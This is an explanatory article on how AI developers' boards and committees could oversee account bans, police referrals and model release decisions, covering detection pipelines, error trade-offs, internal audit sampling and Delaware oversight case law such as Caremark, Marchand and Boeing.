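# Board and committee oversight of safety enforcement decisions at AI developers, including account bans

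## What safety enforcement decisions are and who makes them

AI developers have to decide, many times a day, what to do about people who use their models dangerously. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, both close accounts and restrict what some users can do. OpenAI also reports some users to the police. Both companies also decide whether a new model is safe enough to launch. Employees and executives normally make these decisions. Board oversight is the directors' authority to set the rules for these decisions, review how staff apply those rules, or overturn a decision.

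A safety enforcement decision is a developer's decision to act, or not to act, against a user or a use of its models on safety grounds. An employee who reads an alarming conversation and takes no action has made such a decision. An account ban closes a user's account because the user broke the developer's usage rules. A police referral is a report about a user that the developer makes to law enforcement without having received a warrant or request. A release decision (to launch, delay, restrict or withhold a model) affects everyone who might use the model, and companies handle it very differently from decisions about individual users.

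### One account, step by step

Suppose that a ChatGPT user spends several evenings describing how he would attack his former workplace.

Enforcement can start when software detects possible misuse or when another person reports it. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company scans for misuse with classifiers (programs that sort content into categories such as "threat" or "harmless"), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several run at once, each detecting one type of harm, and together they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

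The software can act before any employee has looked. ChatGPT typically responds to a problematic prompt with a warning or a blocked answer, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. Anthropic can add instructions to the conversation to steer Claude's reply. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat with someone who seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Somebody at the company chose how suspicious a conversation must look before the software reacts, and that choice settles thousands of cases in advance, so it is a little misleading to say that the classifier "decides" them.

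Human review comes next. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged conversation, the conversations around it and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a violation or a risk of real violence, pass the case on for closer study, or dismiss it. At Anthropic, this work belongs to the Safeguards team, whose members come from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. For some kinds of misuse, the team uses software to summarise many individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, because a pattern can be worrying even when no single message is. Human review depends heavily on the step before it. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* states that expert review in its child-safety work happens only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. If the software misses a user's messages and nobody reports him, probably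 no employee will ever read them.

Then the reviewers choose a sanction. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and termination, and says the choice depends on several factors: legal requirements, the severity of the violation, and whether the user has broken the rules before. Bans are meant to be rare on ordinary matters. Violence is an exception, since OpenAI says it has a "zero-tolerance policy" for using its tools to assist in it, so our user would likely lose his account at once. For requests for child sexual abuse material, OpenAI has recently added temporary suspension as an intermediate sanction. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* says the suspension lasts 24 hours, whereas Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests* reports that OpenAI has set no standard length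 and that permanent closure follows only after a separate review. Staff applying a written policy normally make the decision to ban, and OpenAI's description of ordinary bans mentions trained reviewers but no executives.

Banned users can appeal. At Anthropic, they log in with the banned account and fill out a form, and the Safeguards team reviews the case, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. That team also designs the detection systems and enforces the rules, so the appeal stays within one department. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support desk and aims to finish reviewing them within 10 business days, according to its *UK Online Safety Act* page. Users in the European Union can also challenge certain decisions through an internal complaint system and use out-of-court dispute settlement under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries,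 as OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* acknowledges.

Police referrals follow a separate process and do not wait for an appeal. When reviewers see signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates the case further and rates the risk against structured criteria. Its policy calls for notifying the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is its referral threshold. The criteria are flexible enough that a user need not have named a target, a weapon and a date. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

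Senior people do take part in some decisions about referring users to the authorities. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal argued over about ten cases to settle what the company should refer. One case involved a Texas teenager who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided against contacting the authorities. The story relies on unnamed insiders and doesn't establish who approves routine referrals, but it suggests that hard referral cases reach executives, while bans seem not to.

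AI companies largely set their own threshold for alerting the police. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) notes that Canadian banks must report suspicious transactions and that health professionals also have reporting duties, while no clear legal framework tells an AI company when to alert the police. The paper argues for new law and covers only Canada. Reports of child sexual abuse material go through a separate channel, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that runs the central reporting platform. These reports are far more numerous, with 126,597 in the first half of 2026 according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and adding them to police referrals for planned violence would make the totals meaningless.

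Finally, banned users may come back. OpenAI tries to ban any other accounts they hold and to detect new ones as they open them, and Anthropic has defences against fraudulent sign-ups. Software and investigators again do this work, and they don't always succeed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, admitted in a letter to a Canadian minister that the company's system for catching repeat offenders had missed a banned user's second account.

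### Wrongful bans and missed cases

Staff can make two opposite errors in these decisions. A wrongful ban is a ban on a user who had not broken the rules, or whose breach did not warrant one. A missed case is a dangerous user whom the developer failed to detect, ban or refer when the purpose of its policy called for it. A developer can correctly ban a user and still miss the case by failing to refer them. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the first account of the user in O'Leary's letter without referring the user to the police. Eight months later, that user carried out the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

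A stricter rule, meaning one that acts on weaker evidence, misses fewer dangerous users but wrongly bans more harmless ones. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags one harmless user in a thousand would produce 900 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones. If the developer lowered the score needed for a flag, the classifier might catch 99% of the dangerous users but wrongly flag one harmless user in a hundred, producing 990 correct flags and about a million false ones. The developer would find 90 more dangerous users and expose about 900,000 more harmless ones to a possible ban.

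If the company hires enough human reviewers, they will clear most of the false flags. They can't eliminate the trade-off between false flags and missed violations, though, because a reviewer looking at an ambiguous conversation must also decide how much suspicion justifies acting. Lowering that threshold catches more violations but also penalizes more innocent users.

Mistakes about police referrals can do more harm than mistakes about account bans, whether the company refers too often or too rarely. An appeal can restore an account, but it can't undo a visit from armed officers or a shooting that a referral might have prevented. According to Mint, investigators at the 2025 meeting wanted to notify the authorities far more often than the 15 to 30 times a year that was then usual, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company's stated worry about over-enforcement was that police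 arriving unannounced could distress a young person and their family.

OpenAI has since moved toward more referrals, making over 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many arrests or charges followed. A looser threshold probably explains part of the rise over the insiders' figure in Mint, but more users or better detection could also contribute. The total also doesn't show how many of the people referred were dangerous.

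The trade-off holds only for a given quality of detection, because a better classifier can reduce one error without increasing the other. OpenAI claims something like this for its new detector of child sexual abuse images. Business Standard reports that in early internal tests, the detector sent reviewers 48% fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones. This is the company's own result, and the line is much sharper for these images than it is between a violent fantasy and a plan. For conversations about violence, someone still has to decide how many harmless people the company will disturb to find one more dangerous person. Engineers can measure this ratio, but they have no special authority to decide what ratio is acceptable.

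Wrongful bans are also easier to notice than missed cases, because wrongly banned users are angry and can submit a complaint. A missed case usually goes unnoticed until somebody gets hurt, and often it is never noticed, since most people who alarm a reviewer never attack anyone. A manager who judged the policy by complaints alone would see many wrongful bans and hardly any missed cases, but after a massacre all the pressure would be to prevent missed cases.

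### Bans and referrals beside model releases

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. The count includes people who signed up from unsupported countries or broke other terms of service, so the number of bans for dangerous use is lower, but Anthropic does not report that number separately. Even if only one ban in a hundred concerned safety, the company would make more than 600 such decisions a day, too many for any group of directors to review individually.

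OpenAI makes a little over two police referrals a day, few enough for a senior person to look at each one. But if the danger is imminent, the decision can't wait for the next board meeting, or even for the next morning.

Release decisions are few and slow by comparison. A developer launches a handful of major models in a year, and staff spend weeks or months testing each one. The tests produce written results that directors outside the project have time to study before anything irreversible happens. OpenAI has given directors a formal role on this basis. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company announced that its leaders would brief the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a group of directors, on safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee and the full board would have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. The announcement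 also provides for reports on monitoring after release, but it states no role for the committee in banning users or calling the police.

We can learn little about who controls bans from evidence about who controls releases. A committee may have the power to stop a model's launch but no settled role when staff decide whether to report one of the model's users.

### Boards, committees and parents

A board of directors is the group of people with ultimate legal responsibility for directing a company. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect them. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and supervises the rest. Directors act as a group, by vote, and typically meet a few times a year. Management, meaning the chief executive and the officers below, runs the company day to day. The chief executive often sits on the board too, which is one reason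 companies appoint independent directors, who don't work for the company and have no significant financial or personal tie to it that could sway their judgment. Even independent directors get most of their information about the company from management.

A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board has delegated defined powers. Committees meet more often than the full board and can build up knowledge of one subject, such as audit, pay or safety. The terms of the delegation determine whether a committee can decide a matter itself or only advise the full board.

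The largest AI developers have some unusual corporate structures. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI's business is also a PBC, but a nonprofit parent controls it and is supposed to hold it to a charitable mission. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI completed this arrangement in late October 2025, and how much the parent supervises the company is disputed. *Sept 2026 update* (2026), by the campaign group Not For Private Gain, argues that early signs point to less oversight than the restructuring agreements intended and that the nonprofit may lack the staff and access to supervise the company. The group concedes that much of the relevant information is not public.

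An outside review body has only the powers that the company, a contract or a law has given it. The best-known example is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Despite its name, it is not a board of directors. It can take up a single user's case, which directors almost never do, but it can't dismiss Meta's chief executive or set the company's budget.

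Directors therefore have broad power over the company but very little contact with individual bans or referrals, while the reviewers and investigators who handle those cases have little power over the company. A board could in principle narrow this gap, for example by approving the referral threshold or requiring staff to bring it certain cases. OpenAI has written down who may say no to management about releases. It is much less clear who above management can set, check or reverse decisions like those in the example above, where a reviewer closed a user's account and an executive may or may not have sent the user's conversations to the police.

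## How a board can control decisions it cannot take one by one

Directors can't read hundreds of ban files a day, but they can decide what the people who read them must do, which cases must go to someone more senior, and who checks the work afterwards. A board's six main ways of doing this are approving the enforcement policy, reserving some decisions for itself, setting escalation rules, ordering audits of sampled cases, hearing appeals, and reversing management's decisions. Most research on boards at AI developers concerns model releases and catastrophic risks, so applying it to bans and police referrals takes some extrapolation.

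### Approving the policy and the threshold

When directors approve an enforcement policy, they decide in one vote what staff would otherwise decide case by case. OpenAI's referral threshold, for example, requires an "imminent" risk. Directors could decide whether that covers a man who plans to attack his former workplace in three months. If they decide it does, reviewers will refer him and anyone with a similar plan, and no director will need to read their conversations.

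Directors need more than the text to make this choice well. Management should estimate for them how many more people the company would report under the looser reading, and how many of those would probably be harmless. A few dozen anonymized borderline cases would also help. If management presents only one finished policy, the directors can do little except agree.

Vague wording can make a board's vote on a policy worthless. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. The frameworks cover severe risks from models, not account bans, but a referral policy worded the same way would bind nobody, even with the board's approval.

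Even after a board approves a precise policy, an engineer can change how the company enforces it without changing the text, for example by raising the score at which a classifier sends a conversation to a reviewer. To control such changes, the board would have to approve the most important settings along with the text, or require management to return to the board before changing them by more than a stated amount.

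### Reserving decisions

Management may not take a reserved decision without the approval of the board or a committee. Releases are suitable to reserve because they are infrequent and slow. Ordinary bans are not, but a board could reserve some unusual ones, such as banning a news organisation or cutting off every user in a country. Changes to the referral threshold are also clearly suitable.

Voting rules affect whether a committee can act and what happens if it can't. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses groups that an AI company sets up to promote ethical conduct, usually separate from its board of directors. It warns that too high a quorum or required majority may leave such a group unable to adopt decisions, which biases it towards inaction. Deadlock blocks a model launch if management needs the committee's approval, but allows the launch if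 the committee needs a majority to stop it. Requiring a committee to approve bans in advance is a bad rule for users who look dangerous, because deadlock would leave them online.

A common objection to these controls is that directors work part-time. Axon's experience shows why that matters and how reserving a decision for the board could help. The company, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, had an AI ethics board that met officially twice a year, with informal contact in between. In 2022, as Schuett and colleagues recount, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board first, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The board could only advise. If management had needed the board's consent, the plan would have had to wait for a meeting.

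Management can still try to keep a decision out of the class reserved for the board. It might describe a launch as a limited test, or split one large change to the referral threshold into several small ones. Directors would probably not notice unless somebody outside management told them.

### Escalation rules and urgent cases

An escalation rule sets out in writing which cases staff must pass to a higher level, and how fast. Suppose a reviewer who finds both a named target and signs of access to a weapon has one hour to alert a duty manager, who can call the police without anyone's approval. If the manager rejects a referral that the reviewer recommended, the case goes to the head of safety the same day, and the chair of the board committee hears about it within 48 hours.

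This arrangement answers most of the objection that directors are too slow for emergencies, since nobody waits for a director before calling the police. The directors also learn about contested refusals, which might otherwise stay hidden until somebody got hurt. But a manager who must explain every refusal but no referrals will refer more people, including harmless ones, so the committee should review some referrals as well. It also needs the power to call its own emergency meetings. Schuett and colleagues point out that a group can't respond adequately to an emergency if it can meet at short notice only when the company asks.

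The rule has to be narrow enough for people to follow. If a developer bans 20,000 users for violence in a quarter and the rule covers 1% of them, that is 200 cases, or about two a day. Duty managers can handle that many, but directors would soon stop reading them carefully. A much narrower rule would leave more cases to the discretion of the managers whose judgement the committee wanted to check.

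Staff also have to be willing to take concerns to the committee, sometimes against their own boss. A reviewer who thinks her manager wrongly dismissed a threat needs a way to reach the committee without that manager's permission. The committee could meet the head of investigations regularly without other executives present, and it could open a confidential channel for everyone else. Anthropic has something similar for its safety framework. In the version that Stelling and colleagues assessed, staff could anonymously report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the framework, and Anthropic promised a route to the directors for reports about that officer's own conduct. The promise covers breaches of the framework, so it may not help a reviewer who disagrees with a decision about one user.

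### The three lines and the auditor

Directors get most of their information from the managers they supervise, which weakens all of these powers. Companies in banking and many other industries deal with this through the "three lines" model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). Operating teams do the work and manage its risks. A risk function supports and challenges those teams. Internal audit, which the IIA defines by its independence from management, examines whether the whole arrangement works. According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), internal audit reports directly to the board and its committees.

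*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes which roles at an AI company would belong to operations and which to the risk function. Research and product teams belong to operations. Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff belong to the risk function if they only support and monitor. Lawyers who are themselves responsible for ensuring compliance are part of operations.

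Applied to enforcement, Schuett's test classifies the reviewers and investigators who ban users as an operating team, even though most people would call them safety staff. Lawyers who can block a police referral are also part of operations. A company's safety team cannot serve as the independent check on bans if it makes them.

The auditor should report to a committee, not to the executive in charge of enforcement. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a principal-agent problem, in which the board is responsible for a matter but the executives do the work and know more about it. Executives may tell part-time directors only what the directors seem to want to hear. An auditor whose pay and promotion depended on those executives would have the same incentive.

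Schuett distinguishes the chief risk officer, who tells the board how large a risk is, from the head of internal audit, who tells the board how far to trust that report. Suppose the head of safety reports that 1% of bans are wrongful, but the auditor finds that this figure counts only bans that staff overturned on appeal and leaves out wrongly banned users who never appealed. Directors who heard only from the head of safety would have no reason to doubt the 1%.

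A formal reporting line doesn't guarantee auditors' independence. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. A committee can at least choose the head of audit, set their pay and meet them without executives present.

There is little evidence that the three lines model reduces harm. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of respondents reported that their organisation followed the model, but he found no high-quality study of whether it keeps risks at an acceptable level. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But that study was small and measured perceptions, so it is weak evidence about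 whether audit would reduce shootings or wrongful bans. Critics also argue that several layers of control can give a false sense of security, because people in each layer assume that another has dealt with the problem.

AI developers have promised little internal audit in their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 developers, including OpenAI, zero for internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest with 50%. They scored published commitments, so a company could have auditors that its framework doesn't mention.

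*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of models, of the systems around them, and of governance. Bans and referrals fall mostly under systems, which include usage monitoring and incident response. A governance audit would check who may decide and whether staff follow the escalation rules. An auditor who examined only governance could miss a great deal. The paper cites the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had not fixed known weaknesses in its software. The equivalent mistake in enforcement would be to read the referral policy without examining any case files.

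### Auditing a sample: a worked example

These figures are hypothetical. A developer bans 200,000 accounts in a quarter. Internal audit picks 400 of the bans at random, rereads the files and judges 12 bans wrongful, which is 3% of the sample. If the sample matched the whole exactly, the company would have made 6,000 wrongful bans. Samples vary by chance, and the usual measure of that variation is the standard error:

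√(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0085, or 0.85 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from about 1.3% to 4.7%, or roughly 2,700 to 9,300 bans. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The formula is a bit rough with only 12 wrongful bans in the sample, and an exact calculation gives about 1.6% to 5.2%.

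The committee could conclude that the company wrongly bans thousands of people a quarter, and it could reject a manager's claim that the rate is below 1%. It couldn't conclude that the policy is too strict, because the sample doesn't show how many dangerous users the same strictness stopped. Twelve wrongful bans are also too few to show whether one rule or one language causes most of them. If auditors found 20 in the next quarter's sample, the estimated rate would rise from 3% to 5%, but the margin of error on that difference is about 2.7 points, so the increase could easily be chance.

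The auditors will also make mistakes. If they mislabelled 1% of the proper bans as wrongful, about four of the 12 bans they counted as wrongful would be errors. A second auditor could reread some of the files without knowing the first one's verdict, and the committee should ask how often the two disagreed.

Suppose the company also banned 20,000 users for violence that quarter without referring them to the police. Auditors sample 400 of these files and find no missed cases. The earlier formula doesn't work here, because it would give a standard error of zero even though the unsampled files could contain missed cases. The auditors should instead work out how common missed cases could be without any appearing in the sample. If a share *p* of the files were missed cases, the chance of drawing 400 files without finding one would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, so the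 upper 95% bound is about 0.75%, or 150 people.

A committee could fairly conclude from this result that staff were not overlooking several dangerous users in every hundred, but not that they had overlooked none. If only one of the 20,000 were going to attack someone, the auditors would have had a 2% chance of drawing his file, and they might have read it and agreed with the decision not to refer him. Even if staff had missed ten such users, the auditors would have to read about 5,200 files to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one.

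Random sampling is good for measuring wrongful bans but poor for finding rare missed referrals. To find those, auditors should also read every file in which a manager rejected a reviewer's recommendation, and the cases that scored just below the referral threshold. This targeted search would probably find more mistakes per file, but it couldn't produce an overall error rate. Neither method can find dangerous users whom the company never flagged, because the auditors draw only from the files of banned users.

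Auditors would read private conversations, which may include confessions, medical details and a lot of harmless fantasy. Directors don't need to read them and can work from counts and a few summaries without names, while a small number of auditors read the full files. Gomez and colleagues describe several ways to limit access to sensitive material, such as giving auditors different levels of clearance, restricting them to a secure "clean room", and allowing access only for a fixed period. They had model weights and other trade secrets in mind, but the methods should work for chats too.

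Auditing banned users' chats adds fairly little intrusion on their privacy, because reviewers have often read the same messages already. Sampling unflagged users to look for missed cases would intrude much more, since nearly everyone sampled would be innocent and no employee would have had any reason to read their chats. A committee that wanted to know how many dangerous users the classifiers miss would have to accept this intrusion or test the classifiers on invented conversations, which may not resemble real ones.

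The committee must also decide how often to audit. According to Gomez and colleagues, companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year, and quarterly audits are rare because they take so much staff time. A year is a long time for a developer that keeps changing its classifiers. Gomez and colleagues suggest combining annual audits with continuous automated checks, though someone must then review those checks. They also describe rapid reviews of unexpected problems, which take six to eight weeks.

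### Appeals and reversals

Hearing appeals brings directors closest to individual users, but they could hear only a few. If 2% of the 200,000 users banned each quarter appealed, a committee might hear ten of the 4,000 appeals. It would do better to choose cases that raise a general question, such as whether a novelist may ask for a realistic bomb threat, and leave the rest to staff outside the department that made the bans. Meta's Oversight Board also selects its cases.

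Appeals are a poor source of information about referrals. The man who described an attack on his former workplace may appeal his ban, but his former colleagues don't know about the case, so they can't appeal the decision not to report him. From appeals, as from other complaints, the directors would learn about many wrongful bans and hardly any missed cases.

An appeal body needs the power to enforce its rulings. Schuett and colleagues think this is very difficult to arrange for an ethics board inside a company. A contract can make an external board's decisions binding, but if the company refuses to comply, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. The contract could also let the company's directors override a ruling, perhaps only by a majority at least as large as the one behind it. A committee of directors is in a stronger position because the full board can give it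 authority over management.

The power to reverse decisions is broader, because directors can use it without waiting for an appeal. OpenAI's framework for severe model risks lets its board reverse management's decisions, which the SSC reviews on the board's behalf. How much a reversal helps depends on the original decision. Directors can restore a banned account, but they can't undo a police visit. If management decided not to call the police, reversing that decision can prevent an attack only if directors act before it happens. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although people may already have misused it. It can't recall a model that others have downloaded.

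Directors can reverse only the decisions they know about, so their power to reverse depends heavily on escalation rules and audits. Even if they rarely use it, this power may change how managers behave, because managers know they might have to defend a decision. It could also make managers timid. If directors reversed a few bans and never questioned a decision to leave an account open, staff would learn to ban fewer people.

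### Would directors decide any better?

An experienced investigator will usually judge better than a director whether a particular user is dangerous. The case for involving directors is much stronger on the trade-off between wrongful bans and missed cases. Expertise alone can't settle that trade-off, and the executives who would otherwise make the choice have a product to sell. Directors can also overrule or replace the chief executive, which no safety employee can do.

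Directors feel commercial pressure too, most obviously in release decisions, where a delay can cost a developer revenue and let a competitor get ahead. Schuett notes that pausing development is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude their safety measures are adequate. Directors trying to raise money for the company share that incentive.

Directors may find it easier to be impartial about bans than about releases, because a single ban costs the company almost nothing by comparison. It is harder to predict which way they would lean on referrals. Fear of losing users who value their privacy could lead them to report too few people, and fear of lawsuits after a massacre could lead them to report too many. Independent directors would have less money at stake, but they would still care about the company's reputation and their own.

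Another layer of review can also make the people below it careless. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to catch their mistakes. A manager might likewise approve a doubtful decision because the committee will see it next month, while the committee assumes the manager checked it carefully. The company can reduce this risk by making one named person responsible for each referral decision, and by telling staff which cases will get no further review.

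A company can also get rid of an oversight body it finds inconvenient. Google closed its external AI council one week after announcing it, after protests over some of its members. Senior managers or directors can disband an internal ethics board at any time, and a full board can usually dissolve its own committee. Schuett and colleagues think a separate organisation with a binding contract would be more independent, but they expect few companies to agree to one because of that independence.

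## What the law requires of directors and their committees

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors owe the company, even though both have their headquarters in California. Under that law's general duty of oversight, directors must set up a system for reporting serious risks and respond to the reports. The law doesn't specify how many bans to audit or when staff should call the police. Several newer American and European rules regulate AI developers directly, but most of them concern severe risks from models and have few provisions on bans or police referrals.

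Shareholders enforce the duty of oversight through derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. Suppose a chatbot user kills several people, the families sue the developer, and it pays them $200 million. A shareholder could argue that the directors should repay the company because their neglect caused the loss. Neither the families nor a user whom the company wrongly banned can bring this claim.

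### The Delaware cases

Directors' modern duty of oversight comes from *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). The government had spent four years investigating Caremark, a health-care company, over suspected payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent them. Allen, who headed Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, had to decide whether a proposed settlement was fair. An older Delaware precedent allowed directors to trust their employees until something gave them cause for suspicion. Allen thought they had to do more. In a passage that the law firm Simpson Thacher (2020) quotes, he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information systems bring senior managers and the board timely, accurate information about legal compliance and business performance.

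Allen nevertheless thought the shareholders' claims were weak, and he approved a settlement that brought the company no money. The settlement did create a board committee on compliance and ethics, which had to meet at least four times a year.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the closest of these cases to a missed police referral. Employees of AmSouth, a bank, had failed to report customers' suspicious transactions to the authorities, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Shareholders sued the directors and lost. AmSouth had a compliance department, trained its staff and sent its directors regular reports, and the court refused to infer bad faith from the system's failure to catch these customers. The opinion repeats Allen's standard of "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

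Under *Stone*, shareholders can win by showing either that the directors made no effort to set up a reporting system or that they had one and consciously ignored it. The second type is usually brought as a "red-flags claim", which *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) describes as an allegation that the board's information systems produced warnings of wrongdoing and the directors failed to respond.

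The court in *Stone* also classified these failures as breaches of the duty of loyalty, which includes a duty to act in good faith. The classification matters because a Delaware company's charter can protect directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder seeking damages from the directors therefore has to show that they knew they weren't doing their job, not just that they did it badly.

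Marchand, a shareholder in the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, sued after a listeria outbreak linked to the company's products killed three people. Blue Bell had recalled all its products, closed its factories for months and needed rescue financing. According to Mondaq, the complaint alleged that Blue Bell had found increasingly serious food safety deficiencies before the outbreak, but there was no record that the board ever discussed them. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), finding the allegations sufficient for the case to proceed.

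Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations but chose whether to mention food safety. According to an article on JD Supra, the court found this inadequate because food safety was "essential and mission critical" for the company, so the board couldn't leave it to management to decide whether directors heard about it. A mission critical risk is, roughly, one so central to what a company sells that the business can't survive getting it badly wrong. Food safety was easy to classify this way because Blue Bell sold only ice cream. The court required only that the board "make a good faith effort—i.e., try" to have a reasonable system, as quoted in Jones Day (2019).

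Boeing was a harder case, because it had a sophisticated board and many kinds of reports. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, shareholders alleged that none of those reports regularly informed the directors about aircraft safety. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the claims against the directors proceed. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021), she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no system for reporting on airplane safety and responded poorly to red flags, including press coverage of the crashes. The directors then agreed to settle for $237.5 million, a sum JD Supra calls "staggering", and no court ever found them liable.

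The same judge, Zurn, reached the opposite result on 13 August 2026, dismissing a board oversight claim against Boeing. A panel had blown out of a Boeing plane over Portland in January 2024 because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. By then Boeing had reformed its governance and greatly expanded its reports to the board. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, the shareholders filled 95 pages with reports and presentations the directors had received, hoping to show that the directors had ignored dozens of warnings. Zurn concluded that the reports showed directors doing their job. Some of the supposed warnings had nothing to do with the missing bolts, and the board had agreed to slow production to improve quality.

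The two Boeing rulings should reassure directors more than the public. Boeing's new reports protected its directors from a lawsuit but didn't prevent the blowout. A court asks whether directors made an honest effort to stay informed, and it can find that they did even after a terrible accident.

### Why these claims usually fail

Zurn ruled for Boeing's shareholders in 2021 but still called oversight claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win (quoted in Mondaq, 2021). Much of the difficulty comes before trial. A company's board normally decides whether the company should sue. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf without asking the board must show that asking would be futile, for example because a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The Boeing shareholders had to show this with specific facts before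 they could question anyone under oath, and Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* explains that they succeeded for all but one of their claims against the directors.

Those facts usually come from company documents. Delaware gives shareholders a right to inspect certain books and records, and the shareholders in the Boeing case used it well. A judge may infer that a safety discussion never happened if it doesn't appear in the documents the company hands over, as Weil (2021) warns directors. Delaware's legislature narrowed the inspection right in 2025, and shareholders now mostly get formal material such as minutes and board presentations. Internal emails, such as one from an investigator urging her manager to call the police, would be much harder to obtain.

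Plaintiffs must also prove the directors' state of mind. A red flag has to be so clear that ignoring it amounts to knowingly neglecting a duty. Directors who heard a warning, discussed it and chose a poor response will nearly always win.

Directors have less freedom when the warning concerns illegal conduct. In the August 2026 ruling, Zurn distinguished business risks, which directors may weigh against other goals, from clear legal obligations, which they may not decide to disobey. This distinction mattered in the case of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers broke into its product and used it to reach thousands of customers, including American government agencies. Shareholders alleged that the board had assigned cybersecurity to committees but hadn't discussed it for about two years. In 2022 the Court of Chancery accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical for SolarWinds but dismissed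 the claim. The committees had reported poorly to the full board, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the company broke any law about cybersecurity or that the directors acted in bad faith.

Delaware law doesn't require a safety committee, and creating one doesn't guarantee that the full board stays informed. But a committee does help directors prove that they tried to oversee safety. In both *Marchand* and the first Boeing case, the lack of a safety committee was part of the evidence against the board.

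### A board that hears nothing about violent users

Suppose an AI developer's directors receive regular reports about revenue, new models and cyberattacks, but none about users who seem to be planning violence. Staff close those users' accounts and decide by themselves whether to refer them to the police. One of the users then kills several people, and a shareholder sues the directors.

The shareholder would compare the company to Blue Bell. The developer sells little except access to its models, and a reputation for helping killers could drive away customers, provoke regulators and bring expensive lawsuits. Managers could have told the board about violent users but didn't have to, the kind of arrangement that failed in *Marchand*. The directors also couldn't easily claim that they had never thought of the danger, since the Tumbler Ridge shooting received wide coverage and Zurn counted press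 reports among Boeing's red flags. If the minutes don't mention violent users, the judge could infer that nobody raised the subject.

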